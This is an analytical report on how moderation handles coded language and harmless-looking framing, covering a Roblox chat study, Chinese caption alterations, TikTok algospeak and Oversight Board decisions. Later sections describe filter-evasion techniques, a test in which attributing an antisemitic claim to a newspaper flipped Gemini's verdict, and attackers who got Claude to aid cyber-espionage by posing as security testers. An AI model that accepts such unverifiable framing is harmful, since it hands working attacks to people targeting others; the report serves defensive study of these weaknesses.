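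Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, spent a couple of years on escalations. Foreign governments would ask the company to remove "fake accounts" that were genuine accounts critical of them. Sometimes the company resisted. In other cases, she recalled, leaders told staff to comply "because we need to appease the government".

So escalation can mean passing a case to someone who knows more, or to someone with more power. AI could take over much of frontline moderators' role in escalation, and researchers have tested how well it chooses which cases to escalate. But even a model that escalates perfectly would send Disabato's cases to the same leaders. Companies that want escalation to improve accuracy need a record of who asked for a decision and who made it.

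### From posts to accounts

A team can also act against the account behind a post. Under TSPA's sample guidance, a team disables a personal profile when more than 30% of its posts over a set period break the rules. It removes a business account whose description and profile picture violate policy, even if none of its posts do. TSPA stresses that these thresholds are only illustrations, and a company would want something more refined than the 30% rule. That rule protects an active newspaper page with one wrongly removed post, but it also spares an evader who hides 29 violations among 71 harmless posts, and it would disable the profile of someone whose only post was wrongly removed.

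Networks of accounts take more work. TSPA's *The Investigations & Intelligence Lifecycle* gives an invented example in which hate speech rises against minorities in a country called Alpha. Investigators first agree with the policy or product team on what to find out. They check whether user reports have increased, consult experts on Alpha, and may hire a security firm to watch the forums where people coordinate abuse. If a hate term appears there alongside certain nicknames, they search their own platform for those nicknames. They discard false matches, use software to map the links between the remaining accounts, and report to the teams that can change the policy or the product.

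In this example, investigators use a coded term as a lead to find linked accounts. Users may soon drop the term, but the links between their accounts will probably last longer. A team with suitable tools can then act against the whole group at once. Acting on a mistaken link could also close many innocent accounts, so it is very important that investigators discard false matches.

According to the former Meta employee at Forum AI, experience led platforms to use behavioural signals. Teams first built classifiers that analysed words and images, but people evaded them with misspellings, codes and text inside pictures. Behavioural signals turned out to be "far more reliable". A misinformation classifier might barely use a post's content and rely instead on how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. The essay gives no figures to support this. The method can reveal a coordinated campaign,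 but a closed group that quietly uses its own code may produce no unusual pattern of sharing.

Chatbots provide less of this information. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use signals from accounts and across their services, as the essay acknowledges, but their safeguards depend more on the content itself. Coded language and benign framing are therefore probably harder to handle in a chatbot than on a platform with an equally good model.

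Investigations also have limits that better software won't remove. TSPA's *Opportunities & Challenges* advises investigators to use as little personal data as possible, since a company isn't a police force and its staff may lack similar legal protection. Sometimes they should refuse to look further even when a victim asks. An investigation often takes weeks and may find nothing. Even a good one changes little unless the product or policy team acts on it. Outside reviewers may not be able to take part because companies often can't let them see a suspect's full inbox.

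### What companies tell one another

Someone banned by one company can move to another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Defragging Trust & Safety*, written for a 2025 industry conference, points out that each platform may see only part of a threat. A scam might begin on a dating app, continue in a messaging service and end with a bank transfer, without leaving conclusive evidence in any one place.

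The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) looks for a remedy in computer security, where many industries have a centre that collects reports of attacks and distributes them to members. The economic argument is that an attacker profits by reusing a tool against many targets. If the first target warns the others, the attacker has to pay for a new tool sooner. That argument applies better to networks of established accounts than to code words, which are much easier to replace.

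Sharing information about threats raises more concerns for trust and safety teams than for cybersecurity teams. A security warning can often consist of technical details, but a warning about abuse may include account names, behaviour and messages, which privacy law protects more strictly. Companies may also be reluctant to help competitors. Cybersecurity firms had similar fears, including about antitrust law, and the United States did not pass legislation on sharing until 2015. In 2023 the Atlantic Council found that sharing in trust and safety was most established for child abuse, violent extremism and disinformation. For the first two, companies exchange hashes of known files.

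A code word is harder to share than a hash, because the recipient also needs to know who uses it, in what context and since when. Human investigators can exchange this background. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, has held sessions for its members' investigators on new features of extremist content and the resources they need to judge it, according to its *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*. Sharing conclusions without the background is risky, because other companies could adopt one company's misreading of a word.

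### What AI companies should copy

The former Meta employee at Forum AI thinks AI companies should copy less from social media moderation than they might be inclined to. Social media companies spent fifteen years arguing over whether each post should stay up or come down. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer can ask what a good answer would be. The former employee therefore thinks most of the investment should go into training the model to respond well. Checks on the user's request should help the model understand the context, and checks on the finished answer should catch only rare failures.

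Forum AI evaluates models' answers and says it works mostly at the training stage, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument is also about chatbots. Even if a platform trains its moderator, it can't train the people who write the posts, and it still has to decide what to do with each post.

Kelley and colleagues think more can carry over, particularly expertise. People who deal with coded language every day could assemble cases with agreed answers, which developers could use to train and test moderation models. They could also point out where safeguards get in the way of defenders. A model that refuses every subject involving children blocks child safety workers as well as abusers, and may push the workers towards less secure models. The Atlantic Council suggests extending bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, to cover gaps in policies and enforcement.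 This would give people who spot a new way of disguising content a reason to report it, and might have paid the group that compiled Facebook's term lists.

But Blackwell's participants also gave several reasons not to treat human moderation as a model. Companies measured reviewers by how quickly they finished each case, and careful attention to context could hurt their scores. Jan Smole, who had worked at TikTok and Facebook, said reviewers cut corners to meet their targets and made mistakes as a result. Another participant said that in one large dataset, about a third of the annotators disagreed even on posts rated toxic. Outsourced reviewers looked at disturbing material for low pay. On some Facebook teams, many employees left within a year and took their knowledge with them.

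Companies describe the work differently. Microsoft says it coaches its reviewers continuously, offers counselling and periodically checks their decisions. Both kinds of account are biased. Microsoft is describing itself, and Blackwell began each workshop by asking for obstacles to good moderation and recruited many participants through her own contacts. Outsourced moderators were absent, although their conditions were among the main complaints. Still, the complaints came from people in different companies and roles, and TSPA warns in its own guide that investigators burn out when managers add on-call shifts, training and quality checks to their casework.

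AI could relieve some of these problems, since a model doesn't tire and looking at abuse does it no known harm. But it won't make a company use the term lists it receives or resist a government's request. TSPA notes that companies sometimes train classifiers on reviewers' past decisions. Those classifiers may learn rushed reviewers' shortcuts along with the policy. Some of the exposure to abuse also shifts to the people who test the models. A child safety expert who had tested AI models told Kelley and colleagues that the work was hard because it meant thinking like an abuser and then looking at what the model produced.

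Automation also changes the work left to moderators. One participant in the hate and harassment workshop enjoyed easy decisions and thought they taught moderators where the boundaries were. Another feared what would happen once AI handled the obvious hate speech and people were left with coded posts, some of which look like "just a poem somebody wrote". An executive comparing their costs would see cheap software catching the worst abuse and expensive people working through ambiguous posts, and might fire the people. A company that gives the easy cases to AI should expect its reviewers to become slower and disagree more often, and it needs to judge them against the harder cases they now have.

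## Coded language measured on live platforms

Moderation teams can describe the codes they catch but seldom see the ones they miss. Outsiders can find some of those by recording what appears on a platform after moderation. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale, one with chat from Roblox games and the other with captions from Chinese film summaries. The Roblox study followed players who tried again after a filter blocked them. The film narrators disguised words in advance, including many that the platform says it allows.

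### Two million lines of chat

Roblox hosts games that its users build, and many of its players are children. *Open Sourcing Roblox Sentinel* (Roblox, 2025) reports 6.1 billion chat messages a day on the platform. A filter checks each message before other players see it and replaces whatever it blocks with hash signs. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines what gets through. The team recorded the chat on video because Roblox gives researchers no direct access to it and messages soon disappear from the screen.

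The researchers' software joined public servers in four popular Roblox games, recorded the chat window and reconnected every hour to sample other servers. The team recorded each game under both of its age settings, 9 and over and 13 and over. Text-recognition software turned 336 hours of video from 2024 and 2025 into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. In a sample that the researchers also transcribed by hand, it recovered about 92% of the messages. Roblox's filter had masked part or all of 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

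The players didn't know that anyone was recording them. The researchers' ethics board approved this, and the researchers argued that asking for consent would have changed how people behaved. They used only models they could run on their own machines, to keep children's messages away from outside companies, and this ruled out the strongest commercial models.

The researchers divided the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 2,000 and judged 287 (about 15%) of the 1,967 in English to be unsafe. The study counts profanity as unsafe, so the share of conversations in which a child was in danger is lower than 15%.

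The team tested four models on the labelled sample. The best was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which found 205 of the 287 unsafe conversations (71% recall) but also flagged more than 400 safe ones (about 32% precision, though the paper also gives 31%). That is far too many errors for automatic removal, but here the model only picked out conversations for people to read.

Across the whole collection, the model marked 5,208 conversations as definitely unsafe. The researchers sorted them by type of harm and read samples of each type until five rounds in a row turned up nothing new. Of the 440 conversations they read, they confirmed 322 (73%) as unsafe. This is much higher than the 32% in the earlier test, probably because that test also counted conversations the model had marked as only possibly unsafe, or even as possibly safe. Because the 5,208 exclude those doubtful cases, they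 probably leave out more unsafe conversations than a recall of 71% suggests.

| Type of harm | Conversations read | Confirmed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to another platform | 40 | 37 (93%) |
| Bullying and harassment | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Requests for personal information | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Threats and violence | 60 | 49 (82%) |
| Profanity | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Hate speech | 40 | 29 (73%) |
| Self-harm | 20 | 14 (70%) |
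| Grooming | 80 | 54 (68%) |
| Sexual content | 80 | 39 (49%) |

The model was wrong about sexual content more often than it was right. One possible reason is that its instructions listed "talking about gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" as clearly unsafe. The model might have flagged a child who mentioned having two mothers.

### Harm spread over a conversation

Suppose a member of the film forum sends four messages in a row: "you know the captain", "bring tissues", "last ten minutes", "his sister gets the boat". A filter that checks each message separately finds no spoiler in any of them, but anyone reading the thread learns that the captain dies.

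Some Roblox players similarly split messages that the filter had blocked and sent the pieces on separate lines. A moderator can counter this by reading the last few lines together.

Grooming, in which someone gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, takes longer and can be done in ordinary words. One player asks another's age, later asks which other apps they use, and then asks where they live. Children ask each other these questions all the time. In one recorded conversation, two players said they wanted to see each other, then discussed an address and meeting that day. The filter masked one message, but the others still made the plan clear.

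In The Republic's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*, Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, acknowledged this weakness. He said the company's filters tend to look at one line or a few, which works well for profanity, but grooming develops over a very long period. Since late 2024, Roblox has run a second system, Sentinel, in the background of its chat.

Sentinel turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with ordinary chat from users with long, clean records and with 13,000 examples from conversations that Roblox removed for endangering children. The closer a message is to those 13,000 examples, the higher its risk score.

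Sentinel measures the skewness of a user's scores, which rises when a few scores are much higher than the rest. Averaging the scores would hide a few risky messages among many harmless ones. The scores below are invented.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 100 messages | 50 at 0.05, 50 at 0.15 | 96 at 0.07, 4 at 0.82 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Skewness | 0 | 4.7 |

The averages are identical, but the system would flag user B for skewness. It can also flag users whose messages in general strongly resemble the harmful collection. Sentinel escalates these cases to analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, whose decisions supply new examples.

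In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox make about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company's announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases, so outsiders can't calculate Sentinel's precision or recall. In *Welcoming Roblox's Safety Models to the ROOST Community*, ROOST, a group that distributes open safety tools, explains that Sentinel adds up weak signals over a rolling window of each user's recent messages. An abuser who waits long enough between approaches might therefore escape detection.

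Kaushik and colleagues conclude that Roblox moderates chat largely message by message, without using what it knows about a user's behaviour. That fits the chat they filmed. But a recording of the chat window can't show whether Sentinel flagged a user or an analyst reported one, so their evidence is much stronger for the filter than for Roblox's moderation as a whole.

### Trying again after a block

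To study evasion, the researchers sampled users who had at least seven messages masked by the filter and read everything those users had written. The sample included users from each game and from groups with higher and lower rates of masking. The researchers stopped at 94 users and 12,612 messages, when further reading no longer revealed new techniques.

Splitting a message over several lines was the most common technique. Users also reworded blocked messages, respelled them, swapped letters for symbols or shortened words. Code words in the narrow sense appeared only in swearing and insults. Some users probed the filter by trying one version after another, adjusting each based on the result of the last.

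These users learn from each block, and the hash signs show them at once which words failed. Hiding the result from the sender would slow them down, but children whose messages were wrongly blocked wouldn't find out either, as with Facebook's phishing filter.

These users' reasons for evasion varied widely, as did the risks. Some wanted to swear, others wanted to get a child's phone number, and one person rephrased a sentence to get their own first name past the filter.

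The sample of 94 users shows how people respond to a filter, but not what share of blocked users try again, because it could not include anyone who gave up after one block.

Kaushik and colleagues propose two approaches that they did not test. The first is to use a slower, more capable model for users whose messages the filter has masked repeatedly, and to keep each user's record across games. Since a small number of users account for most of the masked messages, this would take far less computing than examining every conversation closely. It would miss a careful groomer who never sets off the filter, so it could supplement a system like Sentinel but couldn't replace one. The second is to catch respellings with simple text matching, which is fast and needs little computing, and save language models for harder cases such as grooming.

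Their results cover only English chat, and the model was instructed to treat anything else as safe. Roblox's own moderation also has a language gap. In November 2026, Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox could catch up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English but had no effective tools for Arabic, and that it had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. The recordings are also at least a year old, but the problem has continued. Moon (2026) reported in *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses* that Australia's safety regulator found Roblox still allowed adults to contact children.

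### Disguising words in advance

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) studies people who disguise their words before any moderator has objected. It covers 200,913 Chinese videos that summarise films, from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where their audiences are much larger. The creators narrate the plot and add captions to the picture. They often alter a word in the caption but pronounce it normally in the narration.

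Software extracted the captions, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o searched them for Latin letters that replaced Chinese characters. In English, a caption might read "the m happened at night" while the narrator says "murder". The model suggested the original word for each replacement, and Zhao checked every suggestion that went into the final dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The study didn't count emoji, omitted words or nicknames, so its totals are a minimum.

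About 80% of the channels altered words at least occasionally, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Zhao's counts by topic add up to about 90,000 alterations in 3.3 million uses of the listed words, or 2.7%.

In some of the videos, the creator interrupted the story to read out an advertisement arranged with a brand. Zhao expected these creators to be more careful because they had more to lose. The table gives the percentage of uses that creators altered.

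| Topic | All videos | Videos with an ad | Same channels, same day, no ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.51 | 3.61 | 6.55 |
| Poison and drugs | 4.25 | 2.56 | 5.41 |
| Weapons | 3.47 | 2.45 | 5.78 |
| Death | 3.23 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Police | 3.18 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Blood | 2.44 | 3.40 | 2.91 |
| Absolute terms ("most", "first") | 1.79 | 3.02 | 2.21 |

Overall, the expectation was wrong. In a regression that allowed for differences between channels, videos with an ad had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than videos without one. For the 189 most frequently altered words, the rate was 3.11 points lower, although one sentence in the paper calls this an increase.

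Absolute terms and words about blood showed the opposite pattern. China's advertising law prohibits claims such as "the best", and Zhao suggests that creators with a sponsor take more care over what the law or the platform explicitly warns against. It is unclear why they take less care over everything else. A sponsor may dislike captions full of stray letters, but the study can't test that, and only 498 videos had an ad.

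Douyin has said publicly that many of the words creators alter are allowed. One of its vice-presidents dismissed the lists of forbidden words that circulate among creators as rumours, and said the restrictions apply only to online selling. Creators still alter the words. Zhao attributes this partly to distrust, and argues that creators respond to what they believe the platform moderates, regardless of what it actually moderates.

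This is plausible, but the study contains no interviews with creators and no data on removals. As a proxy for creators' beliefs, Zhao used two commercial tools that creators consult before posting. One or both tools flagged 61 of 171 real alterations in a sample, and together they raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left unaltered, so they are a poor guide to what creators fear. Creators may also alter words partly out of imitation, or for convenience, because a video posted on several platforms has to meet the strictest platform's rules.

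### Why people who break no rule use codes

In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. The creators' subjects included sex education, sexual assault, race, gay and lesbian life, books and comedy. One sex educator had an anatomical diagram removed while explicit videos stayed up. A creator who taught people about sexual assault said TikTok had flagged a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment", and that disguising the word kept such videos up. Another creator posted a video on gay and transgender issues eleven times before TikTok showed it to a wider audience.

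Creators didn't know exactly what TikTok restricted, so they worked it out by trial and error or copied other creators. When the software seemed to start detecting their respellings, they switched to invented words, emoji, gestures and whispering. Honest users can therefore end up in the same cycle as evaders, changing how they communicate each time moderation adapts.

The researchers found these people through their use of coded words, and only about one in ten of those they contacted took part. In the interviews, some law-abiding people explained why they disguise what they write, but the interviews can't show how many people do this or whether the disguise kept a video up. TikTok has also had more than four years to change its moderation.

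*Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) classifies the ways TikTok users still combine writing, sound and images to avoid moderation. It suggests that these are turning into a register, a style of language used in a particular setting, like the legal English in contracts. If that is right, a coded word will become even weaker evidence of intent, since some people will use it simply because that is how people talk on TikTok.

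Extremists use the same platform features. *Malicious earworms and useful memes, how the far-right surfs on TikTok* (2025) describes far-right users who spread hateful material through shared sounds. The researchers checked which videos and accounts had disappeared and found very few, even where the hatred was explicit in the audio or text. Meanwhile, some sex educators on the same platform were whispering anatomical terms to disguise them.

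### What a disguise should count for

A rule that treated altered captions as violations would have flagged about 30,000 of Zhao's film summaries, and might well have led their creators to disguise the captions more heavily.

A better approach is to work out what the disguised word means and apply the ordinary rule to that meaning. This would allow the film summary and treat a disguised slur the same as a plain one. Decoding should often be easy in Zhao's videos, because the narrator says the original word aloud. Decoding a private code requires someone who knows the group, as it does for human teams. A disguise can still be a good reason to examine a post more closely, as long as the penalty depends on what the reviewer finds.

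Trying again after a block is stronger evidence of evasion than an odd spelling in a first message, because the user knows that the platform objected, but it isn't enough for a penalty by itself. The Roblox player who rephrased a sentence to share a first name and the one who kept asking a child for a phone number both persisted, and they differed only in the content of their messages.

Zhao recommends clearer rules and better-calibrated moderation to restore trust. Douyin's experience suggests that announcements alone won't achieve much. Creators who have lost videos they considered harmless will probably need to see fewer mistaken removals before they return to plain language.

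### What recordings leave uncounted

Neither study measures total evasion. Some of the unsafe messages on Roblox got through without any disguise, so even a perfect count of them would overstate evasion. Zhao's figures understate it because they cover only one type of alteration. They also can't count cases where creators avoid a subject altogether, which Zhao suspects is why politically forbidden names hardly ever appear in the captions, even in altered form.

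Fillies and colleagues used language models in place of human readers in their experiment. Live chat could fill that gap, because a player's reply often shows whether they understood a disguised message. Researchers could use these replies to measure how heavily a message can be disguised before real readers stop understanding it. Kaushik and colleagues didn't count such replies.

The recordings also can't show which countermeasure would work, because nobody changed the moderation and compared the results. Such comparisons are easier in staged attacks, but the attackers are artificial. Roblox could run a live comparison, since each game runs on many separate servers. It could check whole conversations on a random half of the servers and single messages on the rest, then have people read a random sample from each half, including conversations that no system had flagged. If about 15% of conversations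 are unsafe to begin with, reading roughly 2,000 from each half would usually be enough to detect a fall to 12%. The trial would need to run for months, because players would need time to discover the new check and look for a way around it.

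## Harmless-looking framing: what decided cases show

Once a moderator has decoded a disguised word, the ordinary rule applies to its meaning. With harmless-looking framing, the moderator can usually understand the content but has to judge the purpose the poster claims for it. A video of a terrorist's speech may be propaganda, a news report or a warning, and platforms want to remove only the propaganda.

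### Why rules have exemptions

A flat ban on slurs or terrorist material would silence many people who oppose them. Reporters have to show what armed groups say, and someone who complains of racist abuse may need to quote it. Platforms therefore exempt these uses, and evaders can make their own posts look like any of them.

| Exemption | Why it exists | What it can disguise |
|---|---|---|
| News | The public needs to know what dangerous groups say and do | Propaganda posted as a report |
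| Condemnation | People need to show what they object to | Hateful material with a token word of disapproval |
| Satire | Mockery often imitates or exaggerates its target | An attack that the poster calls a joke |
| Education | Health and history need frank words and images | Sexual or extremist material labelled as a lesson |
| Art and fiction | Artists depict things they don't endorse | A slogan or threat presented as a drawing or story |

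Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) found in *Bending the Rules* that Meta's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 1,600 by the end of 2024. Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. The current version lets people use slurs to condemn them, to report on them, or to describe themselves. Even so, five users had to appeal after Meta removed posts that used slurs self-referentially or positively, according to a 2026 entry in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

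Some exemptions are missing from the published rules. In 2021 the Board ruled on a meme that mocked the Turkish government's denial of the Armenian genocide. Facebook had an exception for satire but had left it out of its public standards, according to htxt.co.za's *Facebook will highlight a satire provision in its terms of service* (2021). In 2026 the Board asked Meta for an exception to its privacy rules in a case about news coverage that showed a Russian activist's passport details.

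Meta's exemption for slurs applies only where the speaker's intention is clear, and its policy on dangerous organisations has a similar condition. An honest reporter may fail to meet these conditions because news reports don't normally include a statement of disapproval, while an evader who has read the rule can add one to any post.

### Testing a claimed purpose

A film forum member might post a film's real ending as "a bit of fan fiction". A reviewer can start by ignoring the label and asking what the post does. It gives away the ending whatever it's called, so the label shouldn't protect it.

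Sometimes a label changes what a post does, as when a speaker condemns ISIS while footage of its flag plays. The reviewer therefore needs to know who is posting, for which audience, what the member has posted before, and whether anyone can check the label. A regular writer of fan fiction, posting in a section for people who have seen the film, has a better claim to the label than a new account on a page for first-time viewers. The reviewer can check that claim by comparing the story with the film.

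### Satire that looked like a violation

In August 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, with the actors' faces replaced by those of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for US president and vice-president. The characters on the poster are pinching each other's nipples. Meta removed the post under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed by platform*. The user appealed to Meta's Oversight Board, and Meta restored the post.

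The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) calls the image commonplace, instantly recognisable satire. The Board warned that removing such posts during an election could make it harder to criticise candidates. The image arguably had the visual features described in Meta's rule, but few viewers would have found it sexual.

Rules about dangerous organisations cause similar mistakes. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta removed an Instagram post that criticised Musk for engaging with extremists on his platform. The user explained that the post wasn't meant to endorse Hitler or the Ku Klux Klan, and Meta restored it after the Board raised the case. A moderator that reacts to the names of banned groups will keep making this mistake, because satire about extremism usually has to refer to extremists.

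Moderation still wrongly removes news and educational posts. In *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), Meta acknowledges that it wrongly removed two posts sharing an Ethiopian political party's announcement that it had regained its head office. Meta also removed an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, then restored it with a warning screen after the Board forwarded the user's appeal.

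### A joke that hid an attack

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text made a pun about suicide, and a cheerful line about spring cleaning suggested that transgender people's deaths would be welcome. The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* describes how Meta missed it. Eleven people reported the post a total of 12 times. Meta's software closed 10 of the reports without human review, partly because the post seemed minor and few people had seen it. Two reviewers looked at the other two and left the post up. Users then filed three appeals. One reached a reviewer, who rejected it. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

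Meta said its reviewers had applied the internal guidelines strictly. Those guidelines treated an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea, which the rules allow. When Meta's specialists reviewed the post again, they reasoned that an idea can't hang itself, so the post had to be about people. The Board agreed and found that the post violated the rules on both hate speech and suicide.

A list of known codes wouldn't have helped, because the Board's experts found no sign that people regularly used curtains as code for transgender people. But the user's profile said "I am a transphobe", which broke Meta's rules by itself. The Board listed this among five signs that Meta had missed, along with the two phrases, the number of reports and appeals, and how high that number was for a post with so few views.

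The reports are probably the least reliable of these signs, because people can organise to report a post they merely dislike. The profile is better evidence, since the user wrote it. The account also had enough earlier violations for Meta to disable it. It would be fairly easy to give an AI moderator the profile and the record of violations, but it should use them only to help interpret an ambiguous post, since someone with a bad record can still make a harmless joke.

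### Symbols with more than one meaning

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) concerns three Instagram posts. Two contain the same rune, a letter from an old European alphabet. The Nazis adopted this rune, and white supremacists still use it.

In one, the rune accompanies photographs of a woman wearing a swastika necklace and a T-shirt with a rifle and a white supremacist slogan. The other shows drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation from a German nationalist writer. Its caption neutrally describes the rune's early history and offers prints for sale.

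Meta removed the photographs and left the drawings up, and the Board agreed with both decisions. It found that the signs in the first post might not break the rules individually but together glorified white supremacy. In the second post, the sword could suggest violence, but the Board didn't consider a single sign enough.

The caption on the drawings left out the rune's Nazi history. The Board noticed this but still thought it gave context for the artwork. That may well be right, but someone selling to neo-Nazis could write the same caption. The Board's reasons concern only the post, whereas in the Polish case the user's profile helped show what the post meant. A reviewer with more time could look at what else the account sells.

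The remaining post combined a different symbol, which neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use, with the words "Slavic Army" and an expression of Slavic pride. Most of the Board saw it as glorifying white nationalism. A minority objected that Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, and that the post posed no direct risk of imminent violence. Board members disagreed even after commissioning outside research, so an AI moderator shouldn't be very confident about such a post.

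Meta sorts these symbols by how often people use them harmlessly. Frontline reviewers treat most of them as violations unless the context falls under an exemption. Symbols with common innocent uses, including the rune, are on a short list and go to specialist teams. This is a good use of escalation if the lists are up to date, but Meta told the Board that it had never systematically audited the short list.

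Emoji cause the same problem. In the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), two posts used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. One presented the insult as a joke about football clubs competing for Brazilian players. A classifier labeled that post harmless, and Meta first assigned it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. The other post was a comment in English, but the classifier failed to identify its language and took no action. Human reviewers rejected appeals against both posts. Meta removed them after the Board selected the cases, and the Board agreed that they violated the rules.

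A ban on the emoji would have removed many harmless posts. The Board examined the 150 public posts on Facebook and Instagram that used the emoji and drew the most engagement. The emoji mostly accompanied videos of monkeys, memes and light-hearted pranks, and some people used it to comment on racism they had encountered.

Meta told the Board that it now uses language models for a second opinion on enforcement, mainly for content that its systems have already flagged for removal. Such a check could keep satire like the *Dumb and Dumber* poster from being removed. It would probably not cover a post like the Polish pun, which Meta's systems hadn't flagged for removal. To catch disguised attacks, Meta would also need to have the models review some of the posts it has decided to leave up, starting with those that many people have reported.

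### A page that called itself news

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported the post, but nobody at Meta reviewed it.

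The Board asked Meta who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for using abusive methods to gain engagement, and one because it belonged to the owner of a disabled account. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the video. For the video alone, the Board would have required only a label warning that it was AI-generated and could seriously mislead people, because the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence.

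Checking the page's claim to be a news source therefore achieved more than judging the video would have. But such checks can disadvantage genuine reporters. A registered newspaper can usually prove that it exists, while someone filming a war from their window may have no press card and good reasons to stay anonymous. A platform could count proof of identity in an outlet's favour without treating a lack of proof as evidence of deception.

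### How a newspaper's name changed a model's verdict

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on reckless driving is a standard, which leaves more to the enforcer's judgement. Keydar and colleagues argue that Meta's written policies have become more like rules, while language models enforce them more like standards. They say the models use "rules by the millions", meaning that a model weighs a vast number of small patterns from its training, and nobody can inspect how.

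In one test, Google's Gemini received a short definition of hate speech and a sentence containing a familiar antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of the media. It classified the sentence as hate speech. When the claim was attributed to the *New York Times*, Gemini classified it as not hate speech. When it was attributed to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini classified it as hate speech again.

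Keydar and colleagues treat the source as relevant context and compare the model's behaviour to a judge's discretion. That seems generous, because none of the three versions contained wording that condemned or questioned the claim, and Gemini had no evidence that the newspaper had printed it. If anything, a respected source makes the claim more persuasive. An evader could therefore make a claim look harmless by attributing it to a newspaper, at least with this model and prompt.

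The experiment covers one model and three versions of one sentence, so it can't show how often this happens. The prompt also left out Meta's detailed rules and exemptions, and a model that had them might do better. But the result is a good reason to test whether an AI moderator accepts claims it can't check.

Making the model follow the rules more literally wouldn't necessarily help. Keydar and colleagues warn that strict training could remove the sensitivity to context that makes language models useful for moderation. The Polish case supports their warning, since the reviewers there followed their guidelines and missed the attack.

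### Turning decisions into tests

Board decisions are useful for testing AI moderators because they come with reasons. A team can check whether the model reached the same result and whether it relied on the same facts. The team can also change one fact at a time, for example by keeping the Polish picture but replacing the pun with an innocent remark about home decoration, which should change the verdict. Adding "according to a newspaper" to an attack shouldn't change the verdict unless the report exists and the post is really discussing it.

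The team should also reword the cases, since a model may have been trained on the published decisions. Where the Board was divided, the team should record the division instead of a single correct answer. The answers for older cases may need updating, because Meta dropped some of its restrictions on hateful speech in January 2025.

These decisions can't show how often moderators make mistakes. The Oversight Board can't hear every appeal and gives priority to cases with wide impact, as its *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* explains. It issues a summary decision only if Meta reverses its own decision after the Board selects the case. Every summary decision therefore involves a reversal, whether Meta got one case in ten wrong or one in ten thousand. The Board also had to drop one case because the user deleted the post, according to its *Board to Address AI-Generated Video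 of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

The number of upheld decisions would also be a misleading measure of success. The Board officially upheld Meta's decisions on all three posts with symbols, but the "Slavic Army" post dated from April 2016, and Meta removed it only after choosing it for referral to the Board in 2024. The Board also found that Meta didn't collect detailed enough data on how it enforces its rules on symbols.

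### Novelists, researchers and security testers

Chatbot users claim good purposes too. They may say they are researchers, novelists or security testers, and many of them are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers in a cyber-espionage campaign had persuaded its model Claude to help them by presenting their work as legitimate security testing.

On a platform, the audience sees the frame along with the content, so a condemnation can change a post's effect. The frame around a chatbot request has much less effect on what someone can do with the answer. A working poison recipe given to a novelist works just as well outside the novel. The chatbot also usually can't call an employer to check whether a user who claims to be a tester is one.

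AI companies can respond in several ways, which suit some users better than others.

| Response | Novelist writing a poisoning scene | Tester attacking a client's network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the likely effect of the answer | Gets the scene, since suspense and suspicion harm nobody | May get a refusal, since a working attack could harm others | Many answers help attackers and defenders equally |
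| Limit the detail | Gets the scene without the dose | Gets an explanation of the flaw and how to fix it, but no working attack | A user may collect the details over several conversations |
| Check identity | Gains little, since anyone can write a novel | Can show who they work for | A real name doesn't prove a good purpose |
| Verified access | Rarely needs it | Gets a less restricted model after the company vets them | Honest people without credentials miss out, and attackers may steal or buy accounts |

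The advantage of the first two responses is that the chatbot doesn't have to work out who is lying. It can write a frightening scene for any user without giving the dose. This works well for fiction, which seldom needs the dangerous detail, but badly for security testers, who may need a working attack.

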